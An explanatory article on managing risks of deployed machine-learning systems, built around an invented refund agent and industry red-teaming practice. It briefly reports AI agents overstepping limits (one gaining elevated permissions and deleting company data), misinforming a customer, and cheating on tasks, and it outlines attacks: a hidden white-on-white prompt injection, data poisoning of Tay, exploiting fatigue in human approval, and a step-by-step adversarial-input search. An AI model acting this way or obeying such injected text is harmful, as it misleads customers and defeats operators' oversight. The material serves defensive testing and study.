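# Red teams, stress tests and kill switches: managing the risks of deployed machine-learning systems

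## How deployed machine-learning systems fail, and the two kinds of response

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer finds patterns in data, or solves a problem, without a programmer writing out the steps. Almost all AI in current use relies on it, according to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Banks use machine-learning systems to score loan applications, trading firms to place orders, robotaxi companies to drive cars, and many other businesses to answer customers. Any of these systems can fail after release, sometimes in ways its makers never considered. Organisations can look for failures in advance by testing their own system with difficult or hostile inputs, and they can prepare a way to halt it if it fails anyway.

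A *deployed system* is a trained model in real use, together with the software, data, tools and people around it. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. They are often different companies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, warns that a deployer may not realise that its use of a system carries different risks from those the developer considered.

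### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Suppose a shop wants a program to decide on refunds. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule, such as paying if the customer bought the item within the last 30 days and has not opened it. Anyone who can read the code can predict what it will do with a purchase 31 days old. A machine-learning developer might instead collect thousands of past cases with the decisions that staff made, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those decisions. The finished model is that set of numbers, billions of them in a large language model. The 30-day rule isn't written anywhere in it, even if the model behaves as though it were. To find out what the model does with a new input, someone has to run it.

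Nobody can test a machine-learning model on every possible input. This is a particular problem for security engineers, whose usual method is to understand how a component works, test it for weaknesses, and then fix or accept what they find. "Unfortunately, it's hard to do this with ML," the NCSC research lead Kate S. said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* adds that every retrained version of a model needs a new security assessment, which for some applications could mean several a day.

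Some specialists think people overstate the difference between machine-learning systems and conventional software. OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* reports that Victoria Pillitteri of NIST described AI systems at an agency workshop as "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra". This is partly right. Large conventional programs also surprise the people who wrote them, and much of a deployed system consists of conventional parts, such as databases, access controls and logs, to which long-standing practice applies. The difference is clearest after something has gone wrong. An engineer can usually trace a wrong output in conventional code to a faulty line and correct it, but with a learned model the engineer retrains it or puts a filter around it, then has to test again to find out what else changed.

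### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online retailer uses an *agent* to handle refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. The retailer's agent is a language model connected to its mailbox, order database and payment system. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order, compares the request with the refund policy, and sends the money or writes a refusal. It works around the clock and handles 10,000 cases a day, about seven a minute, without an employee approving each one. The *failure rate* is the share of cases in which a system fails by some stated criterion. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, ten customers a day would get the wrong outcome.

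The retailer is invented, but real companies have had similar problems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after the flight. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal analysis, argues that customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot that carries a company's branding and has an official customer-service role. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a smaller case at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap. Because of a typo, an email offered a subscriber 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48. When the subscriber asked about it, the company's agent confirmed that the price would more than double, though the true increase was about 5%. The company suspended the agent.

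### Where failures come from

A model is least reliable on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. The difference can be hard to spot when each event is ordinary and only the number happening at once is new. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the jams. Although the cars could handle any single signal, the checking procedure around the model was a bottleneck. Waymo had set it up during early deployment and had not yet adapted it to its present scale.

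Other inputs are *adversarial*, meaning that somebody has deliberately built them to make a model fail. With language models, the most common kind is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions inside text that the model is only supposed to read, and the model follows them. A customer's email to the refund agent might include a notice, in white letters on a white background, that the policy has changed and every claim now qualifies. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes systems that draw in text from outside sources, as the refund agent does, as highly susceptible to this. An attacker can also act earlier, in a *poisoning* attack, by getting malicious data into the training process. The damage then shows only when the model is in use.

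People can misuse a system that is working correctly. A language model that can write a good letter of complaint can also write a fraudulent one, because the two tasks are much the same for the software. O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a chapter from a practitioners' handbook, separates abuses from attacks and failures when it classifies AI incidents. These categories blur in practice, but they call for different remedies. A customer who lies convincingly to the refund agent about a broken vase is misusing it, while one who hides instructions in the email is attacking it. A more robust model would resist the hidden instructions but still approve the false claim, so preventing that fraud takes something like requiring a photograph or limiting claims per customer.

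Systems can also fail at their connections to other software. A model's output is only text or a number until another program acts on it, and how much harm it can do depends on what that program allows. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent gained elevated permissions and deleted company data within nine seconds. Less dramatic faults are probably more common. If the retailer's payment system sends the money but returns an error message, the refund agent may try again and pay twice, even though the language model is working as intended.

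Lastly, the world changes after release while the model stays the same. A postal strike would bring the retailer many honest complaints about missing parcels, and a model trained on years with fewer such complaints could misclassify them as fraud. NIST notes that such shifts in data can be large and unexpected, and can affect a system in ways that are hard to understand.

Several of these failures look alike from the outside. The NCSC advises designers to ask what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose, whether from an attack, unfamiliar inputs or drift in the data. It also advises them to ask how they would notice, since they cannot rely on the model to detect the rise. Operators can often halt a system before they know the cause, but they need to know it to repair the system.

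### Measures before a failure, and measures for after it begins

A *hazard* is a way in which the system could cause harm. The refund agent, for example, could pay people who are owed nothing or refuse people who are owed money. A *risk* is a hazard weighed by how likely it is and how bad its result would be, which is close to NIST's definition. Projects usually record ratings of both in a risk register. The *residual risk* is whatever remains after all the chosen measures are in place, and nobody should expect it to reach zero. According to the NCSC, complete security against attackers can never be guaranteed. NIST argues that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen regardless and the attempt can waste scarce resources.

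A risk has two parts, and a response can reduce either one. *Proactive* measures come before a failure and mostly make it less likely. A *red team* is a group that an organisation assigns to attack or misuse a system, with permission, to find its failures. A *stress test* uses inputs chosen to be difficult, unusual or hostile. Red teams run stress tests, but an automated suite can also run them every night without a team. For the refund agent, the inputs might include emails that switch language halfway, claims on orders that never existed, and the white-on-white notice.

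*Reactive* measures are used once a failure has begun, and mostly limit its harm. A *kill switch* is a mechanism, separate from the system's normal operation, that halts all or part of it. The *operator* is the person who watches the system in use and can stop it, and a *trigger* is the observation or threshold that justifies a stop. The *safe state* is the condition in which a stopped system is expected to cause the least harm. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Cars left stopped at the junctions could have blocked emergency vehicles. The *fallback* is whatever does the work while the system is stopped, such as staff, fixed rules or an earlier model.

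NIST's presentation *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* lists measures of the two sorts next to each other:

| Prevention | Response |
|---|---|
| Data management | Decommissioning mechanisms ("kill switches") |
| Risk transfer, such as insurance and warranties | Incident response plans |
| System modification, such as model editing | Recourse and feedback mechanisms |
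| Software quality assurance | Monitoring of bias, performance and security |
| | Information sharing |

The table omits testing because NIST places it under a separate function, Measure, whose findings the measures in the table address. Two entries don't quite fit their columns. Insurance shifts the cost of a failure but doesn't prevent it, and monitoring counts as a response but has to run from the first day to detect failures. The columns are therefore a poor guide to when each measure is used. It is more useful to classify measures by whether they keep a failure from starting or limit the harm from one that has started.

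The kill switch is the second kind of response, but an organisation has to design it before release because a manager cannot arrange it in the minutes after a failure. A stop that runs through the failing system may fail too, so engineers need to build a separate way to cut off the agent's tools and permissions. The organisation also has to define the safe state in advance. For the refund agent, this might mean completing or reversing any payment in progress, sending no new ones, and keeping unread emails in a queue. That queue grows by about 417 emails an hour, so trained staff with logins and enough free time must be ready to take over.

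Many organisations appear unprepared to stop a failing AI system. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea* reports a survey by ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, which found that more than half of UK businesses do not know how fast they could stop their AI in a crisis. Preventive processes are also uncommon. In a 2025 study by the British standards body BSI, 30% of businesses had processes to assess AI risks and mitigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. The AI, Data & Analytics Network reported from the same study that 29% had a process for managing AI incidents. These figures are self-reported, and a process that exists on paper may not work in practice, so the share of businesses with working processes could well be lower.

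### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman and learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft had some reason for confidence. Its related chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, and Tay's developers had added guardrails, including canned answers on certain inflammatory subjects.

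Any checks Microsoft ran on its chatbot Tay before release missed problems that Twitter users found within hours. O'Reilly treats the case as data poisoning: users sent the bot racist and sexual messages, which entered its training data, and it then produced similar messages. That probably explains only part of what happened, since many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat after them. But Tay also produced offensive replies without that prompt, including a denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft first deleted individual posts, then suspended the account 16 hours after launch, when Tay had posted some 96,000 tweets. It blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

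Tay was easy to stop because nobody depended on it, so Microsoft needed no fallback and could safely leave the bot silent. The retailer with 10,000 refund requests a day would need a fallback, because it could not safely leave them unanswered. But a week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it, and the bot got stuck in a loop, replying to itself several times a second with "You are too fast, please take a rest" in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again and made the account private.

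## Internal red teams: who is on them and how an exercise runs

Microsoft set up an internal red team for AI in 2018, two years after Twitter users publicly manipulated its chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages. Armies and computer security teams had long used red teaming.

### From war games to AI companies

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early 19th century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Some military units also challenged ideas. In 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the Yom Kippur War proved them wrong, Israel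 created a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against prevailing assumptions.

Computer security mainly adopted the practice of staging break-ins. The US Air Force published an assessment of weaknesses in the Multics operating system in 1974, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" to do similar work on their own networks.

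People who attack systems for a living with the owner's permission are often called *ethical hackers*. According to IBM's *What is ethical hacking?*, they agree with the owner on the timing, the methods and the systems they may test, and they do no damage. Their techniques are largely the same as a criminal's, so the permission matters a great deal. In Britain, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime even if the intruder only wants to expose a weakness for everyone's benefit.

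Microsoft's AI red team at first attacked older kinds of model, such as image classifiers. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the team "had to start all over again" when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, because its tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked. Anyone who could type could now attack a model, including what Kumar calls "kids with a creative potty mouth". In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

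### One exercise, step by step

Suppose the online retailer puts its refund agent through such an exercise a month before launch. The exercise starts with a document setting out its scope and rules. Google's rules are a useful model, and Daniel Fabian, who directs red teaming there, describes them in *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). The team may attack only systems that Google's parent company fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and it may not touch real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would expose some. Staff set up synthetic accounts as targets instead. The retailer would need invented customers and orders, and a copy of the payment system that moves no money. If it rents the language model or the payment service, it would also need its suppliers' consent, because it has no right to attack another company's computers.

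Next, the retailer decides how much access the attackers get. With only an email address, they are in the same position as a real fraudster. If they can also read the agent's instructions and see which tools it can use, they will probably find more flaws in a week, including ones a dishonest employee could exploit. Some scenarios assume the attacker is already inside the company's network. For these, Google's traditional red team sometimes gains that access first, so that the AI red team can spend its time on the AI system.

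The team then chooses which harms to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's team starts with the damage that could follow in real use, rather than a list of known tricks, and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. That damage depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same language model is a much greater risk summarising patient records than helping with short stories. For the refund agent, the list might include revealing one customer's address to another, as well as wrong payments and refusals. Working backwards from the address, the team would look at the order database and ask whether the agent can open orders that don't belong to the person writing.

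The testers then begin their attempts. Google's team first defines an attacker's abilities and goal, then plans the steps that attacker would take. The retailer might choose a customer who lies about a broken vase and a professional with 50 accounts. It should also include an honest customer who writes angrily in Polish, since the agent can fail people who mean no harm. Because a model's answers vary, testers repeat each attempt many times, usually with software that sends variations of an input and scores the replies.

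The red team logs everything. At Google, the log is an audit trail that protects both the live systems and the testers, and it lets the company's defenders (the *blue team*) tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare the log with what the defenders noticed. This comparison tests both the agent and the retailer's ability to respond. If the red team collected 40 false refunds and nothing unusual appeared on the operator's screen, the retailer has a monitoring problem that no change to the model will solve. A useful entry also gives the exact version of the system and the number of tries, since a failure that appears once in 20 attempts may not reappear when an engineer tries to reproduce it.

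Rating the findings causes arguments, so it helps to settle some of them beforehand. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, so that nobody redefines a failure after seeing it. They write for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such testing, but the advice is sensible. They also score the request separately from the answer, so it is a serious finding if an innocent question returns a stranger's address, but not if the agent turns down an obvious fraud. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. This matters for a refund agent, which could prevent all fraud by refusing every request.

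Repairs often leave the model alone. NVIDIA, whose red team had assessed dozens of AI applications by October 2025, described its three most significant findings together with remedies:

- Some applications ran code that a language model had written, without enough isolation. NVIDIA recommends limiting the model to a fixed list of permitted functions, or running the code in a sealed environment.
- Some let a model search documents that the user had no right to read, or let outsiders add documents to the collection. The remedies include checking how the application handles each user's permissions, and keeping authoritative documents in a store that few people can change.
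- Some displayed links and images from the model's output in a way that could send private data to an outsider. NVIDIA recommends loading images only from approved sites and showing users the full address of a link.

In the refund agent's case, the payment system could independently check that an order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. A fraudster who got the model to approve a refund would still have to get past those checks.

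The exercise ends with a retest. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it, repair it and verify that the repair has caused no new problem. They warn that without this loop red teaming is only for show. Verifying a repair takes more tries than people expect. Suppose an email about a made-up order won a refund in one of 20 tries, and that this is the true rate. If the repair did nothing, another 20 tries would still produce no refund about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The team would need 59 tries without a refund to bring that chance below 5%. It should also rerun a batch of honest claims, because a filter that stops the fraudulent email may stop genuine ones that look like it.

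Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls *break-fix cycles*, when it trained its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer this to a single round, partly because repairs can introduce new risks.

### What Microsoft learned from a hundred products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (assistants inside other software) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

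The team describes each finding in the same terms. There is a system under test and an *actor*, the person whom the tester imitates. The actor uses some *technique*, which works because of a *weakness* in the system and leads to an *impact*. The actor need not be hostile. Two of the paper's five case studies show how much ground the scheme covers:

| | Video-processing application | Image generator |
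|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hostile user | Average user |
| Technique | Uploading a malicious video file | Asking for pictures of people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | An outdated video-handling component | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Possible access to internal resources, with higher privileges | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

The flaw in the video application was an old, familiar one that let an outsider make the company's server send requests into its internal network. It was not specific to AI, and testing the model alone would have missed it. The developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to the internal network.

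To test the image generator for gender bias, testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", sent each one 50 times, and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. They repeated each prompt because one picture of a male boss isn't evidence of bias, since the generator has to draw somebody. Fifty pictures can show a tendency, though people may still disagree about what mix would be fair.

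Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the whole body of work:

1. Testers should understand what the system can do and where people will use it. Some attacks work only on models capable enough to understand them, so trying them on a small model wastes time.
2. Breaking an AI system rarely takes advanced mathematics. Real attackers mostly use simple methods, and these often work as well as the sophisticated ones in research papers.
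3. Red teaming differs from benchmarking, in which every model answers the same fixed set of questions. A benchmark makes comparison easy but covers only harms that somebody has already defined.
4. Automation helps a team cover more ground. It also lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs.
5. People remain essential, for judging specialised or culturally specific answers and for noticing when an answer would upset someone.
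6. Harms such as bias and offensive content are widespread but hard to measure. One bad answer doesn't reveal how likely the next one is, or why the model produced it.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones. Engineers should assume that a model that reads untrusted text might output anything, including private information in that text.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. A realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

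These are practitioners' judgements about their own work. The paper counts operations and products but not flaws found or repaired, so it doesn't show how much safer the products became. The lessons are still credible, because a team that wanted to impress would hardly stress that simple attacks work or that its job will never end.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises a list that the team published in April 2025, based largely on interviews and forecasts. A year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of the predictions and disproved others, and the team added seven categories of failure. It most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval. People who have to approve many requests get tired, and a series of steps can look harmless one at a time while adding up to something nobody would have allowed.

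This is a problem for a retailer that plans to have a clerk approve every refund over $200. Microsoft recommends building the approval request from the action the agent is about to take, because the agent's own description of it may be misleading. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, so the clerk's attention is more useful on a payment than on a draft email.

### Who is on the team, and whom it answers to

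Microsoft's team is unusually broad. Kumar lists experts in fields including neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, as well as military veterans and people who have been to prison. Members speak 17 languages between them. NVIDIA describes a narrower group of data scientists and security professionals who specialise in attack. Google's dedicated AI team works alongside a traditional red team and draws on the company's threat-intelligence staff, Google DeepMind researchers and a separate group that tests for abusive content.

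The differences partly reflect what each team looks for. A security engineer can recognise stolen data but may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. Microsoft's testers have posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, and are working with specialists in psychology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. For the refund agent, the most valuable expert may be a clerk who has handled refunds for ten years and knows the false claims people make about parcels.

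Red teams need speakers of other languages because safety training in one language may not carry over to another. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the safe behaviour transferred surprisingly well, but leave open whether it would do so in languages with less training text. Translators alone are not enough, because what counts as an insult or a political provocation also differs between countries.

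Small companies can't hire such a team and may not need one. NVIDIA divides an assessment into parts that an organisation can give to whoever has the skills. Security staff look for conventional flaws, machine-learning researchers look for weaknesses in the model, and responsible-AI staff look for harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to keep these people on the same or neighbouring teams because they learn from one another.

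NVIDIA's red team is part of information security, where the company also manages risk and compliance. Google's team writes up its results as "attack narratives" and sends them to the teams concerned. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. Separating the red team from the product team is useful because people who have spent a year building a refund agent tend to test whether it works as intended, and they have a launch date to meet. A tester who reports to the product team's manager may also feel pressure to find fewer problems.

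The drawback of separation is that the red team can't make anyone act on its findings, and product managers can leave an awkward one in a queue until after launch. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify. It seems reasonable to ask at least that somebody outside the product team sees the full list and that a named person signs for each finding left unfixed.

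The work can also harm testers, who have to read any violent or abusive material they get the model to produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that team members need mental health resources and ways to step away. Automated scoring can spare people some of the reading, but a person still has to judge the cases that software can't, and these may well be among the most unpleasant. The burden depends heavily on the product. The refund agent's testers, for example, would mostly read about missing parcels.

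### Do red teams start too late and look too narrowly?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming at AI companies has lost much of its original purpose. They see the practice as a way of thinking critically about a whole project, closer to Israel's "opposite side" than to a break-in. They think most companies focus on flaws in individual models and neglect the people, organisations and other software around those models. They also object that companies test systems after building them, when the most important mistake may have been deciding to build them.

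Their alternative spreads the work over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who the project might harm, and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and whether other systems still depend on the one being retired.

The refund agent shows why the early questions could be worth asking. Ordinary code could approve every claim on an unopened item bought within the last 30 days, leaving only the harder cases to the language model. A persuasive email could then influence fewer payments. A team brought in after the agent is finished is unlikely to propose this, because by then its job is to attack the design it has been given.

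The complaint about narrowness doesn't fit the large companies' accounts very well. Only about a quarter of the products that Microsoft tested were models, and the flaw in the video application was outside the model. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only after a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act. Microsoft likewise says that tests of a model alone will miss several of the failures it found in agents. The companies are describing their own work, but it is the practice that their critics want. However, by a system they mostly mean software. Majumdar and colleagues would also examine management incentives and how a company makes decisions, which get little attention in either account.

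The complaint about timing is stronger. Kumar says that Microsoft's team tests products before customers get them, and NVIDIA's team examines systems before they go into production. Both teams start after someone has decided to make the product. Microsoft calls red teaming the first step in identifying potential harms, followed by measurement and management, but that step can still come late in a product's life.

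NVIDIA comes closest to answering the objection. Its framework covers a system from the first discussion of the idea to the end of the system's life, and it recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In one, a customer asks about personal information that has ended up in the training data of several models. This kind of exercise doesn't require a finished system, so the retailer could hold one in the first week of the project.

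There is a better case for involving a red team in a system's design than in the decision to build it. Skill at breaking software doesn't qualify anyone to judge a business case, and a team that regularly opposed new projects might find product managers less willing to cooperate. But Microsoft notes that some protections for agents, such as verifying the identity of each agent that sends a request, cost substantially less to build in at the start than to add after deployment. The red team therefore needs to be consulted before the design is settled, though it doesn't need a veto over the project.

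Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA may also be unrepresentative of the industry, because companies with large, confident red teams are the most likely to write about them.

### What outsiders can see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers disclose about 30 prominent AI agents. The researchers searched documentation, websites and published papers up to the end of 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own safety document, known as a *system card*: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the published evaluations covered the underlying model, so the complaint about narrow testing may apply better to these companies than to Microsoft's or Google's red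 teams.

A company that publishes no test results may still have tested its agents. The software company HubSpot, for example, says that an outside firm tested the security of its agents, but it gives no method or results. Companies can fairly withhold details of a weakness they haven't yet fixed, but that doesn't justify withholding a summary of what they tested, how many serious problems they found and how many remain. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, which suggests that developers publish numbers more readily when the numbers help sales.

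A retailer would probably build its refund agent on a business platform, the type of product for which Staufer and colleagues found the least safety information. They found nothing for 66% of the safety items they looked up on such platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. A buyer can ask the vendor for test results before signing a contract. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should assume that its own exercise will be the first test of the system.

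Outside testing could fill some of the gap. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that there are many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An outside evaluator doesn't answer to the company's managers, but may still rely on the company for access to the system.

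Some outsiders publish safety results regardless of what the developer discloses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 model releases and includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A retailer could use it to choose between models but would still have to test its own agent, because the tracker's fixed tasks don't include the retailer's refund policy, order database or payment system.

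## How stress-test inputs are made

The obvious first test of the refund agent is to replay the retailer's years of old customer emails. Most of these are routine, and an agent that handles them well may still fail on unusual ones, so a stress test needs harder inputs than the archive supplies. It also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Software testers call the lack of such a check the *oracle problem*. An experienced clerk could decide every test claim by hand, but that soon becomes too expensive.

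If claims differed in only ten respects, such as language, product and reason, with five possibilities for each, there would be 9,765,625 combinations before anyone varied the wording. A tester can't easily work out which ones to skip. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain that a model's weaknesses come from a complex interaction between its training data and its training algorithm, and are often hard to predict before training is complete. Testers therefore have to choose a very small sample, which they can do in several ways.

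### Inputs computed from the model

A tester who has a copy of the model can calculate which small change to an input will most increase the model's error. The calculation is easiest for a *linear* model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the retailer asks for photographs of damaged goods and has a small linear model check them. The features are the brightness values of 1,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1. A total score above zero means that the model reports damage. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and so does darkening a pixel with a negative one. The tester changes every pixel by the same small amount *e*, always in the direction of its weight's sign. Each pixel then adds *e* times the absolute size of its weight:

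change in score = *e* × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the average absolute weight is 0.1 and *e* is 0.05, changing each pixel by at most a twentieth of its range raises the score by 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5. A photograph of an intact vase that scored −3 now scores 2, so the model classifies the vase as damaged. The opposite change would lower the score of a photograph of a broken vase from 3 to −2.

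The effect depends on having many features. With ten pixels, the same step would move the score by only 0.05. It also depends on choosing the direction of each change well, because random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.1 in size and the tester chose each pixel's direction at random, the score would typically move by about 0.16 (0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000), far too little to reverse the decision.

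This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With *e* at 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

A neural network isn't linear, but software can calculate its *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step in the direction that the gradient indicated. The best direction changes as the image changes, however, so several small steps usually work better than a single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version a standard test:

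1. Set a limit on how far any pixel may move from its original value, and start from a random point within that limit.
2. Calculate the gradient for the current image, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error.
3. If a pixel has gone past the limit, bring it back.
4. Repeat until the error stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the worst result.

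Failures are easy to recognise. The tester knows the right answer for the original photograph, and the change is too small to alter that answer, so any other answer from the system is wrong.

A search that finds nothing proves much less than one that finds a failure, since a better search might succeed. Mądry and colleagues ran theirs from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and got very similar results each time, which suggests that it wasn't missing much. But they accept that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst input. Researchers later retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the original tests had overstated most models' accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

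Developers can harden a model by training it on inputs of this kind, though this makes it somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image models, published up to 2024, with unhardened ones. The 30 hardened models that classified everyday photographs averaged 73% accuracy on normal images and 47% under the standard attack. On normal images, they were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than unhardened models of the same or a similar design.

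Whether hardening a model is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) calculate the break-even point, assuming that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a hardened one has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. By the same formula, a loss of 8.5 points would be worthwhile only if about 9% of inputs were attacks. A retailer might reasonably accept that loss at a lower share of attacks, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly.

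The method normally requires the model's weights, which a retailer doesn't have if it rents a language model over the internet. A tester can sometimes compute the input on a substitute model instead, since Goodfellow and colleagues note that one altered image often fools models of quite different designs. But the simple methods that real attackers prefer can also fool a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have slipped past a phishing detector. The pages' makers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The retailer should probably reserve computed inputs for a component that it owns and that a fraudster could profit from fooling, such as the photograph checker.

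### Blur, bad weather and spelling mistakes

Most bad inputs are accidents. For example, a customer photographs a vase in a dark hallway, or types a complaint on a phone while walking. To imitate such accidents, a tester needs ordinary inputs with known answers and a program that degrades those inputs. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, established a standard way to stress-test image models. They applied 15 disturbances at five strengths each, covering noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Their score averages the results across all of these, whereas the computed attacks search for the single worst change within a limit. They found that image models had become much more accurate since 2012, but that the accuracy lost to disturbances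 had hardly shrunk in relative terms.

A disturbance that barely changes how a picture looks can cause more errors than one that changes it a lot. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 kinds and strengths of disturbance. On one set of questions, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur that left the picture looking almost normal lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from distorting the image or resampling it, as software does when it resizes a picture.

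The retailer's software may resize every photograph before the model receives it, so the tester should send photographs through the complete system. The tester should also check whether a disturbance has changed the right answer before counting a different answer as a fault. Saxena and colleagues report large losses when they inverted an image's colours or turned it upside down, but inverting the colours may change the right answer to a question about the colour of a cup, and turning the image over may change which object is on top.

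The simplest way to disturb text is to add typing errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a typist normally hits with different hands. It uses the keyboard layout of each language. On average, English-speaking judges found 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with about five out of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard.

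Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 12 languages. The Qwen family's score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to around 45 when about one word in ten contained an error. Errors reduced performance more on mathematical problems than on simple judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. The models also performed better with realistic errors than with random ones, perhaps because their training text had included real typing errors. A tester who scatters random letters through an email may therefore underestimate how well the agent will perform in use.

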